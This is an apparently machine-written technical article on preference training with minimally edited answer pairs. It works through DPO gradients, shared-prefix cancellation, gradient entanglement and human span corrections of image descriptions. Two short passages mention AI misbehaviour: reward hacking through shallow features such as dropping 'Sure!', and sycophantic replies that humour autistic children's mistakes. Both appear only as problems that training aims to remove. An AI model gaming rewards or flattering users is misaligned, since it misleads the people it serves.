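# Minimally Edited Rejected Answers and Token-Level Contrast in Preference Training

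## Preference pairs that differ in one span

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then shifts the model towards the better answer and away from the worse. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it among three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The other two are instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers piece by piece, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Preference training provides a coarser signal than instruction tuning because it compares whole answers.

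The two answers in a preference pair usually come from separate attempts at the prompt, so they differ almost everywhere. In some datasets, however, the answers are identical except for a short span that a person or a model has deliberately damaged or corrected. The hope is that if the answers differ only in one number, for example, training will teach the model about that number and change nothing else. Whether this happens depends on how training turns a preference between whole answers into changes in the probabilities of individual words.

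### One label and many tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a number or a full stop. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

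Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi$ the probability the model assigns.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give their usual names: the chosen answer, written here as $y^+$, and the rejected answer, $y^-$. The older way to learn from such pairs has two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with one loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a single pair, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is

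$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $\ell(y)$ compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answer. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed and is normally a copy of the model from before preference training. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. With a smaller $\beta$, the probabilities have to move further to produce the same drop in the loss.

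Putting the sum over tokens into the loss splits each of the two log-ratios into one term per token. The implicit token reward is

$$r_t(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $y_t$ under the model being trained and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, both given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The margin $M$ is the sum of these rewards over the chosen answer minus their sum over the rejected answer. The loss is then simply $-\log \sigma(M)$. Before the first update the two models are identical, every token reward is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the margin grows.

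Standard DPO applies one preference label to every token. Each token of the chosen answer enters the margin with a plus sign and each token of the rejected answer with a minus sign, all multiplied by the same $\beta$, whether or not the token had anything to do with the verdict. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out that a worse answer often contains valid facts and correct intermediate calculations, which standard DPO penalizes along with the mistake. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of what they call uniform aggregation.

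Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) offer a more favourable view of DPO in *From r to Q*. The original derivation treated the whole answer as one action that earns one reward. They derived the same loss with each token as a separate action, and argued that a DPO model can represent any assignment of rewards to individual tokens. They also reported that trained models do some credit assignment, meaning that they identify which of many steps earned the result. I think the two views are algebraically compatible because the loss depends only on $M$, and many different splits of $M$ over the tokens give the same loss.

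A model can learn to separate the tokens that affect quality from those that don't, even if no single pair requires it to. Across a large dataset, tokens that don't affect quality should appear in chosen and rejected answers about equally often, so their effects on training should roughly cancel. Minimal edits are meant to produce that cancellation within each pair.

### Minimal edits and a running example

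A minimal edit is a change to a short span of an answer that makes the answer better or worse and leaves the rest of the text as it was. Suppose a prompt asks for the cost of 12 apples at 3 dollars each, with 6 dollars off the bill. The chosen answer is:

> 12 apples at 3 dollars cost 36 dollars. With a 6 dollar discount the total is 30 dollars.

One rejected version changes only the first result:

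> 12 apples at 3 dollars cost 38 dollars. With a 6 dollar discount the total is 30 dollars.

Another also carries the error forward:

> 12 apples at 3 dollars cost 38 dollars. With a 6 dollar discount the total is 32 dollars.

If every word, number and full stop counts as one token, each answer has 20 tokens. In the version that ends in 30, the first six tokens are the shared prefix, "38" is the edited span, and the remaining 13 tokens are the shared suffix. Edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The version that ends in 30 has an edit distance of 1 from the chosen answer, or 5% of the length, and the version that ends in 32 has an edit distance of 2.

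The smaller edit leaves a final 30 that does not follow from the line before it, since taking 6 from 38 gives 32. Because 30 is the right answer to the question, a grader who checked only the last number would pass it. The same grader would fail the version that ends in 32, even though its subtraction is correct. The terms for the shared prefix cancel exactly in the margin, but the terms for the shared suffix may not, because its tokens follow different text in the two answers. A model will not generally give "30" the same probability after "38" as after "36".

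As a hypothetical example, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let training raise the probability of "36" at the edited position from 0.6 to 0.9 and lower that of "38" from 0.05 to 0.01. If we ignore the other tokens, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.60. Most of this gain comes from lowering the probability of "38", which was already unlikely. That change adds about 0.16 to the margin, while raising the probability of "36" adds about 0.04.

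An edit can either damage a good answer to create the rejected one or repair a flawed answer to create the chosen one. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) uses damaging edits, with a model inserting small mistakes into its own correct mathematical solutions. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used repairing edits in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, where a stronger model revised answers from the model they were training. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, used both directions in one dataset, which they built to stop a model from humouring autistic children's mistakes in therapy dialogues. When the model's reply was sycophantic, it became the rejected answer and GPT-4.1 repaired it. When the reply was sound, it became the chosen answer and GPT-4.1 wrote a worse counterpart. The direction of the edit determines which answer is on-policy, meaning that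 the trained model produced it or would be likely to produce it.

Edits described as minimal vary widely in size. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) measured an average edit distance for ordinary pairs of 427 tokens between two answers from the same LLaMA-2 chat model, and 542 between answers from two different models. The therapy replies are far shorter, at around 13 to 17 characters, but the two answers in a training pair were on average only 37% similar by edit distance. The average was 26% where the child had changed the subject, because steering the conversation back requires changing more than one word.

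### What the edit should remove

The clearest statement of why anyone would go to this trouble comes from Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, who had people correct the false segments in machine-written image descriptions. They divide the difference $Y$ between a better and a worse answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the preferred behaviour, such as being truthful. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that correlate with the better answers in the data but don't affect human judgement, such as frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the many ways to word the same thing. The equation classifies these differences but does not measure them.

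A rejected answer to the apple question, written from scratch, might read: "Sure! A dozen apples comes to 38 dollars, so you pay 32 after the discount." The wrong product belongs to $Y_p$. "A dozen" in place of "12" is noise. "Sure!" is also noise if it occurs equally often in chosen and rejected answers. If it is more common in rejected answers across the dataset, it is shallow bias, and a model can widen its margin by dropping the word without getting better at multiplication. Fitting this bias leads to reward hacking, in which the model scores well through an unintended feature. Noise does less harm because it doesn't push the model in any particular direction, but it obscures the useful signal, so the model needs more examples to learn it. Yu and colleagues argue that correcting only the faulty segments excludes both bias and noise.

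Ordinary preference data gives some reason to worry about the bias. Huang and Goyal built one dataset by always taking the chosen answer from a stronger model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. The stronger model used more emojis, and this difference showed up in the output of the models they trained. After training, a small LLaMA-3.2 model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. Across their training sets, larger edit distances were associated with smaller improvements (correlation −0.51). This supports using closer pairs in general, but the answers still differed by hundreds of tokens and the datasets varied in other ways, so the correlation cannot establish what happens at an edit distance of one or two.

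Evidence on edits themselves comes from older work on classifiers. In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports that a network that read only the hypothesis, and so could not properly do the task, still reached 69% accuracy on a standard test. Its accuracy fell to 44% after it was retrained on data that included human-edited versions of the examples. The edits had paired the same hypothesis with different labels, so the network could no longer rely on the hypothesis alone.

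A minimal edit removes shallow differences outside the edited span, but it can still introduce a bias inside it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns that changing one intended attribute of an answer may accidentally change irrelevant features too. The apple example has this flaw, since both rejected versions replace a number with a larger one. If an editor did this throughout a dataset, the answer with the smaller number would always be preferred, and every pair could still have an edit distance of 1.

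### Localization and concentration

If a model improves after training on pairs that differ in one span, there are two possible explanations. One is localization, where training has changed the model's behaviour on the feature that made one answer better, including in new wordings and contexts. The other is concentration, where training has put large updates on a few token positions, whether or not the model has learned the feature behind them. Some concentration is likely in any case because so few tokens differ. Localization needs separate evidence. A growing margin between the preferred and rejected answers is not enough, because the margin would grow under either explanation. Success on new pairs from the same editor is weak evidence for the same reason.

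Errors absent from the training data are a better test. Suppose the rejected answer in every training pair gets a multiplication wrong in a sentence about the price of goods. If the model has learned to multiply correctly, it should also make fewer mistakes about seats in rows or the area of a room. If training has only concentrated its updates on the edited span, the model may pick better numbers after the word "cost" and do no better elsewhere.

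Results on a different kind of mistake, such as adding the discount instead of subtracting it, are harder to interpret. If the model has learned only to multiply correctly, it would show no change, which would not count against localization. It should improve if it has learned the broader feature that each number must follow from the ones before it. The 36/38 pair is consistent with both features, and also with a preference for smaller numbers, so anyone who claims localization has to specify the feature before running the test. Concentration gives no reason to expect a gain on the discount error and does not rule out a loss.

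Such losses do occur in classifiers. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a hypothesis about two children eating, which an editor makes false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model that learns from this pair alone can rely entirely on the verb, and will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three". They also prove that, in a simplified linear model, editing only some of the reliable features leaves a larger error than adding no edited data if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

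In their experiments, they sorted human edits by type, trained on one type at a time and tested on the others. On natural language inference, a classifier trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, against 74.9% for a baseline trained on the same amount of unedited data. On edits involving negation, it scored 55.0%, well below the baseline's 69.3%. Training on replaced phrases, a much broader category, did little harm and sometimes helped. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, training with replaced words beat the baseline on every other type of edit, but only 683 of the 9,427 examples were edited. The variety of the edits and their share of the data thus seem to matter as much as their size. These models only labeled existing text, whereas a model trained with DPO has to write its own, so the results show how training on a narrow set of edits can hurt performance on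 other types, but not how often this will happen in preference training.

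## What a one-span edit does to the gradient

To see how narrow edits act on a model that writes its own text, we have to follow the DPO loss down to the model's parameters. The gradient of the loss gives its slope with respect to each parameter, and a training step moves every parameter a little way downhill. For one preference pair, the downhill direction is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-M)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\right]$$

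Each term in the brackets is the direction that would make one token more likely, and the terms have the same signs as in the margin. The reference model affects the gradient only through the margin $M$. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.12 once the margin reaches 2, so a pair changes the model less after the model has learned to separate the pair's two answers.

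The same factor multiplies every token's gradient, but tokens can still differ in influence. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that their gradients may be very different before this scaling. *ConfPO* (2025) reports a long-tailed distribution of gradient sizes in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a few tokens far above the rest in both preferred and unpreferred answers. The sample was only ten sentences, but it suggests that gradients are somewhat concentrated in ordinary pairs too. A minimal edit changes which terms remain after the subtraction.

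### The prefix cancels and the edited token does not

In the apple example, both answers begin "12 apples at 3 dollars cost". The terms for these six tokens cancel in the gradient, as they do in the margin, because each token has the same context in both answers. They cancel throughout training unless dropout switches off different parts of the network for the two answers.

*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for models that extract structured records from text, and treats it as a drawback. If the model is unsure of a correct token in the shared prefix, DPO gives that token no direct support. A pair that differs only in "36" and "38" will not directly teach the model to copy the price correctly from the prompt. This restriction is the purpose of the edit when the goal is to change only the multiplication.

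At the seventh position the answers part. Before a network assigns probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$ and $p_j$ its probability, the log-probability of a token $a$ has the slope

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j = a] - p_j$$

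where $\mathbb{1}[j=a]$ is 1 if $j$ is the token $a$ and 0 otherwise. The context is still the same in both answers, so "36" and "38" compete within one set of logits. Subtracting the slope for "38" from the slope for "36" removes the $p_j$ terms:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\left(\log p_{36} - \log p_{38}\right) = \mathbb{1}[j = 36] - \mathbb{1}[j = 38]$$

Apart from the common factor, the DPO loss at the edited token pushes the logit of "36" by +1, the logit of "38" by −1, and every other logit by 0. This push does not depend on how likely either number already is, and it weakens only as the margin grows. With plain imitation of the chosen answer, the push on "36" would be 0.4 if its probability were 0.6, and would fade as that probability approached 1.

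Suppose the model gives "36" a probability of 0.6, "38" a probability of 0.3, and all other tokens a combined 0.1. Training then raises the logit of "36" by 0.5 and lowers the logit of "38" by 0.5. The unnormalized weights become 0.6 × 1.65 = 0.99, 0.3 × 0.61 = 0.18, and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 1.27, gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.14 and 0.08. The other tokens lose about a fifth of their probability even though their logits don't change. One of them might be "thirty", the start of a correct answer written in words.

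### How far one position has to move

With the earlier example's $\beta$ of 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a log-ratio difference of 20 nats between the chosen and rejected answers. One nat, the unit of the natural logarithm, corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. At that margin the loss is about 0.13, down from 0.69 at a margin of zero.

Two unrelated answers of 20 tokens each could spread the 20 nats over 40 positions, at 0.5 nats each. Each chosen token would become 1.65 times as likely and each rejected token 0.61 times as likely. An even split is an idealization, since a token with probability 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats. But it shows how modest the change per token can be when the total is spread over many tokens.

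If the answers differ at one position and the suffix contributes nothing, that position has to supply all 20 nats. The odds of "36" against "38" must then grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Starting from two to one, they would end near a billion to one. Even raising the probability of "36" from 0.6 to 1 would add only 0.51 nats, so the other 19.5 have to come from lowering the probability of "38" to about one in a billion.

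Training may stop long before a margin of 2, but $\sigma(-M)$ falls slowly. When the odds reach a thousand to one, the model writes "38" only about once in a thousand attempts, yet the margin is just 0.62 and $\sigma(-M)$ is still at 70% of its starting value. This is a simple case of concentration, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the model has learned to multiply.

### The suffix does not cancel

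The changed context after the edited span affects some shared tokens more than others. The two gradients of "dollars", the word right after the edited number, may be very similar, because the choice of number hardly affects whether "dollars" comes next. Both may also be small, because a token the model predicts with near certainty has a small gradient with respect to the logits. The shared token "30" near the end is far more sensitive to the edit.

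Suppose that after "36" the model gives "30" a probability of 0.90 and "32" a probability of 0.05, with 0.05 for everything else. After "38" it gives "30" only 0.20 and "32" 0.70, because 38 minus 6 is 32, with 0.10 for everything else. If each context has its own logits, the loss pushes them as follows, before the common factor:

| Text at the final result | Push on "30" | Push on "32" | Push on all other tokens |
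|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chosen: "30" after "36" | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Rejected: "30" after "38" | −0.80 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| Rejected: "32" after "38" | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

When the rejected answer ends in 30, training lowers the probability of "30" after "38", although 30 is the right answer. This push (−0.80) is nearly as strong as the one on the mistake itself (−1). Training also raises the probability of "32", so the pair teaches the model to carry its error through to the end. That lesson is defensible, since a final 30 doesn't follow from 38. But the person who changed "36" to "38" meant to teach multiplication, and the pair also teaches subtraction.

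When the rejected answer ends in 32, the loss instead penalizes a correct subtraction from a wrong starting number and raises the probability of "30", which the preceding text does not support. This effect is weaker because "32" was already likely in that context. Carrying the error forward makes the rejected answer more coherent, but part of the penalty for the multiplication error still falls on the subtraction.

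With a small $\beta$, training can easily widen the margin through these later tokens. If the probability of "30" after "38" falls from 0.20 to 0.01, that adds 3 nats to the margin without any improvement at the mistake itself. A one-token edit therefore concentrates training on one position only if the model's later predictions barely depend on that token, but in mathematical text they often depend on it.

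Fodeh and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call gradient dilution, in records written in JSON, a format with named fields and many brackets and quotation marks. Once an earlier label differs between the two answers, the gradients for a later bracket or field name need not cancel, even if it is the same in both. In their two datasets, the tokens that directly determine a scored decision make up about 20.0% and 13.4% of the output.

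These percentages count tokens and do not measure how much each token contributes to the gradient. A hundred brackets that the model predicts with near certainty may contribute less than one uncertain label. But Fodeh and colleagues also tracked the gradients during training, and found that DPO and several variants put a visible share of the update on brackets, field names and other formatting. They grouped tokens by function, not by position relative to the edit, and some of their rejected records were missing a whole entry or had an extra one. Their measurements therefore support the general point about dilution, but do not isolate the gradient from the tokens that follow a one-token substitution.

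### When the logits cannot move independently

The calculations above assume that training can adjust each logit independently, but in a real network the same parameters produce all the logits. The network computes a token's logit by combining the hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far, with a list of numbers specific to that token. If training shifts the hidden state towards "36" and away from "38", it also changes the logits of other tokens whose lists are related to theirs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because of this, training can make the chosen answer less likely even when each answer is a single token.

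Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what such sharing does to the two answers as wholes. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, $g^-$ the gradient of the rejected answer's, and $\eta$ the size of the training step. After one small step on one pair, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-M)\left(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-\right)$$

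$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\beta\sigma(-M)\left(g^+\!\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2\right)$$

The inner product $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ measures how far a step that raises one answer also raises the other. It appears in both equations, and Yuan and colleagues call the resulting dependence gradient entanglement. Three outcomes are possible, apart from exact ties:

- If the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen answer rises and the rejected answer falls.
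- If it is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$, both answers fall, and the rejected one falls further.
- If it is larger than $\|g^-\|^2$, both answers rise, and the chosen one rises further.

The inner product cannot exceed both squared lengths, because it is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The margin grows in all three cases, because the difference between the two changes is proportional to $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. For example, if the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −4, before multiplying by the common factor. Both answers become less likely, but the loss still falls because the rejected answer's log-probability drops by more.

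A single token can also lose probability inside an answer whose total probability rises. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) shows, with a token-level calculation, that this happens to a chosen token when its own gradient points against the pair's combined update. The paper also notes that its equations describe plain gradient descent on one pair. Real training averages over many pairs and usually rescales the result with an optimizer such as AdamW, so the actual step can differ.

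Yuan and colleagues extend their condition to other losses that compare two answers. How a loss weights the answers affects how large the inner product can be before the answers' probabilities move together. Some losses, such as SPPO, avoid the direct comparison. SPPO sets a separate target for each answer, and they find that the chosen answer's probability rises more easily than under DPO, but so does the rejected answer's.

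### What shared tokens do to the inner product

Near-identical answers should have similar gradients, so minimal edits seem likely to cause entanglement. Yuan and colleagues study simplified models to find out which tokens are responsible.

They start with answers of one token each, in a model that can train only its last layer, where the hidden state becomes logits. They assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over $M_0$ tokens, including the chosen and rejected ones. If $h$ is the hidden state, then

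$$g^+\!\cdot g^- = -\frac{1}{M_0}\|h\|^2, \qquad \|g^+\|^2 = \|g^-\|^2 = \frac{M_0-1}{M_0}\|h\|^2$$

The inner product is negative, so the chosen token's probability rises and the rejected token's falls. Under these assumptions, a one-token difference is not a problem by itself.

A shared prefix can change the result for the whole answer. Suppose both apple answers stop right after "36" or "38". Let $A$ be the sum of the gradients of the six prefix tokens, $b^+$ and $b^-$ the gradients of the two numbers, and $h_L$ the hidden state from which the model predicts the number. The prefix cancels, so the update follows $b^+ - b^-$. But the update can still alter the probability of the prefix, because the prefix depends on the same parameters. Under the assumptions of the one-token case, the derivation by Yuan and colleagues gives

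$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \propto \|h_L\|^2 + A\cdot(b^+ - b^-)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \propto -\|h_L\|^2 + A\cdot(b^+ - b^-)$$

The term with $A$ is the change in the prefix. It is the same in both answers, so it has no effect on the margin. If it is larger in magnitude than $\|h_L\|^2$, it makes both answers more likely or both less likely, depending on its sign. The prefix can therefore change even when it cancels exactly in the loss, and the loss doesn't respond to that change.

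Yuan and colleagues conclude that a long prefix makes this side effect more likely. Length alone isn't enough, however. In their last-layer model, a prefix position with hidden state $h_i$ contributes

$$(h_i\cdot h_L)\,\left[p_i(38) - p_i(36)\right]$$

to the shared term, provided the token at that position is neither number. Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for a token at that earlier position. After "12 apples at", the model would give very little probability to "36" or "38", so the prefix would hardly move. An earlier mention of "36" would have a larger effect, because the update raises that token's logit directly. Full training changes the lower layers as well, and then this formula no longer limits how far the prefix can move.

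For the suffix, Yuan and colleagues use an even simpler model in which the logits themselves are the parameters. The answers have the same length and differ at one position. At that position, the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to $1 - p_{36} + p_{38}$, which is never negative. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, this factor is +0.7 for the chosen token, and the corresponding factor for the rejected token is −1.3. The problem arises after the edit, where their calculation applies the gradients from both contexts to one shared set of logits at each position, as though the network had to make a single adjustment for what follows "36" and what follows "38".

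In the table's example, this assumption determines whether "30" becomes more or less likely after "36". With separate logits, its log-probability rises by 0.015 after "36" and falls by 1.14 after "38", leaving out the common factor and treating all other tokens as one. With shared logits, the combined push on "30" is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70, so its log-probability falls by about 0.11 after "36" and by 1.02 after "38". The model becomes less likely to give the right total even after a correct multiplication, though the margin still grows.

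More generally, the shared token becomes less likely in the chosen answer if the model already gives it a higher probability there than in the rejected answer and gives every alternative a lower one. This is common because a correct step usually makes the correct next step easier to predict. But the coupling in this model comes from the choice to share the logits. A real network reuses its parameters across the two contexts but can still distinguish "36" from "38", so its behaviour probably lies between the two calculations.

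### How Yuan and colleagues tested the account

To examine shared tokens in a trained model, they used GPT-2, a small language model, on a sentiment task. In one version, the answer was a single token. The other versions added a short or long suffix, so one answer might be "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the other the same sentence with "negative" in place of "positive". During DPO training, they measured the cosine similarity of the two answers' gradients, which is the gradients' inner product divided by the product of their norms. For one long example, they also compared the gradient of every token in one answer with that of every token in the other.

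The inner product of the gradients could be large for whole answers even when it was small for individual tokens. This fits the idea that shared words can hide a clear contrast where the answers differ. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the condition for the chosen answer's probability to rise and the rejected one's to fall still held in the suffix tests. The experiment therefore supports their account of where similar gradients come from, but does not show that a shared suffix lowers the probability of the chosen answer.

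They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on human comparisons of summaries. During training, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries tended to rise and fall together while the margin grew. The summaries were not minimal edits of one another, so entanglement does not require near-identical text. For the same reason, we cannot use these results to determine how much a one-span edit adds to entanglement.

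Yuan and colleagues proposed two changes to the loss. One normalizes the gradients of the two answers, so that the update follows

$$\frac{g^+}{\|g^+\|} - \frac{g^-}{\|g^-\|}$$

To first order, this update cannot lower the log-probability of the chosen answer or raise that of the rejected one. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen answer's log-probability now changes by +0.33 and the rejected answer's by −0.5. With minimal edits, however, the shared prefix no longer cancels if the two gradients have different lengths, because the loss divides the prefix's two copies by different numbers. Words unrelated to the mistake then affect the update again.

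Their other proposal is a sparse mask, which counts only a few tokens of each answer towards the margin. If the mask kept only "36" and "38", it would remove the unwanted lesson about subtraction. If a pair's only shared text is a prefix, the mask would not change the update, because the prefix terms already cancel. Training on "36" and "38" could still change the prefix's probability through the shared parameters. Yuan and colleagues reported no results for either loss, so there is no evidence yet that the mask improves what the model learns.

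## Human corrections of image descriptions

Yu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on human span corrections in December 2023, the year before Yuan and colleagues published their analysis of shared tokens. Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt, and they often hallucinate, meaning they mention objects that aren't in the image or get a number, colour or position wrong. Image descriptions suit minimal edits because an annotator can check each phrase against the picture and change "two cups" to "three cups" without touching the rest.

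About 1,400 prompts came from an existing instruction dataset and from description requests that GPT-4 had written. Muffin, the model that was later trained, answered each prompt, and annotators rewrote the hallucinated segments. Muffin's original became the rejected answer, and the corrected version became the chosen one. The answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and other errors for 6.8%.

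A typical answer has two or three corrections, so these pairs are less tidy than the apple example. Only the words before the first correction cancel exactly in the gradient.

### Extra weight for the corrected words

Yu and colleagues argued that the corrected words are the best evidence of what the annotator objected to, so they should count for more. Their variant of the loss, dense DPO, replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its tokens:

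$$s_\pi(y) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in U} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma |C|$$

Here $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ is the set of tokens in corrected segments, and $x$ includes the image. The weight $\gamma$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The normalizer $N$ stops longer answers from getting higher scores.

In the apple pair, 19 tokens are unchanged and one is corrected, so $N$ is 19 + 5 = 24. The corrected number carries 5/24 of the weight, about 21%, and each other token carries about 4%. Plain DPO gives every token a weight of 1, so even the corrected number has less weight in dense DPO than in plain DPO. To reach a margin of 2 through that position alone, dense DPO needs a log-ratio difference of 19.2 nats, while plain DPO with the same $\beta$ needs 4. Switching between the two losses at a fixed $\beta$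 changes how far the model has to move as well as which tokens matter most.

The normalizer $N$ also affects the probability of the shared prefix. If an annotator replaces one token with two, $N$ becomes 29 for the chosen answer and stays at 24 for the rejected one. The prefix terms then have weights of 1/29 and 1/24, so training slightly lowers the prefix's probability. If the correction is shorter than the error, training raises it.

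### What the corrections achieved

On Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with a full list of what the image contains, the share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for the trained model. GPT-4V, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, was at 13.6%. On 146 answers that people checked for every kind of error, the trained model hallucinated in 55.5%, compared with 74.7% for Muffin and 45.9% for GPT-4V. These rankings are now mainly of historical interest. The paper's ablation, which left out one ingredient at a time, is more informative about the edits.

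The corrections were not the only ingredient. The team also trained Muffin on VQAv2, a set of questions about images with human answers, and stopped cropping the training images, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of answers out of 146 gives the following:

| Training | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
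| Muffin | 109 | 49 | 24 | 38 |
| VQAv2 only | 95 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 84 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Corrections with dense DPO | 81 | 32 | 11 | 21 |

Half of the overall improvement, 14 of 28 answers, came with VQAv2 alone, without corrections. But the corrections seem responsible for the fall in object errors, because VQAv2 alone did not reduce them.

The evidence for the extra weight is much weaker. The difference between 57.5% and 55.5%, which Yu and colleagues present as an advantage of dense DPO, is only three answers, and the sampling error of either rate is about 4 percentage points. Position errors fell by six answers, but number errors rose by four, even though a wrong number is the kind of short, well-defined mistake that extra weight should help with. On a second benchmark, MMHal-Bench, dense DPO was ahead by two answers out of 96, but those 96 prompts are among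 the 146, so this is not independent support.

To show the value of corrections over rankings, the team trained their model on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF, instead of their own data. The model hallucinated about as often with these pairs as it did with only 200 corrected answers. The team credits the corrections' clearer labels and more direct feedback on the faulty segments. However, the prompts, the annotators and probably the model that wrote the answers changed along with the form of feedback. A corrected answer also contains information that a ranking lacks, because the annotator has looked at the image and supplied the right object or number. A cleaner experiment would have the same annotators both rank and correct the same Muffin answers. A third set, with the corrected facts in completely new wording, would show whether keeping the edit small matters.

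Another test comes closer to measuring localization. Vision-language models tend to report objects that are common in a scene, such as a person in a street, even when they are absent. For four kinds of scene, Yu and colleagues compared how often each model hallucinated the scene's common objects in images of that scene and in all images. The rate was higher in images of the scene by an average of 1.7 points for their model, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5, an open model of the time. They took their model's small increase as a sign that the corrections had taught it the limits of reasonable guessing.

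But the model trained on corrections hallucinated these objects less often everywhere, so the same relative increase adds fewer percentage points. Averaged over the four scenes, its rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose from 21.8% to 31.0%. Both are relative increases of a little over 40%, which means the errors depended on the scene about as strongly in both models. Since the test leaves out Muffin itself, it cannot show whether training changed that dependence.

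### Marking an error without replacing it

Annotators can also mark a bad span without rewriting it. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) collected 16,000 descriptions that the model InstructBLIP wrote for 4,000 images. Ten annotators marked segments as accurate, inaccurate, or analysis, which covers subjective remarks such as a comment on the mood of a street. Each annotator first had to score at least 85% on a set of example tasks.

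This dataset, M-HalDetect, has no chosen and rejected answers, so its authors applied a DPO-like loss to each segment separately. For a segment $s$ that follows the text $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\log \sigma\left( \pm\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid c)} \right)$$

with a plus sign if the segment is accurate and a minus sign if it is inaccurate. Nothing cancels here. Training reinforces every accurate segment and lowers the probability of every inaccurate one, but gives no direct indication of what should replace an error.

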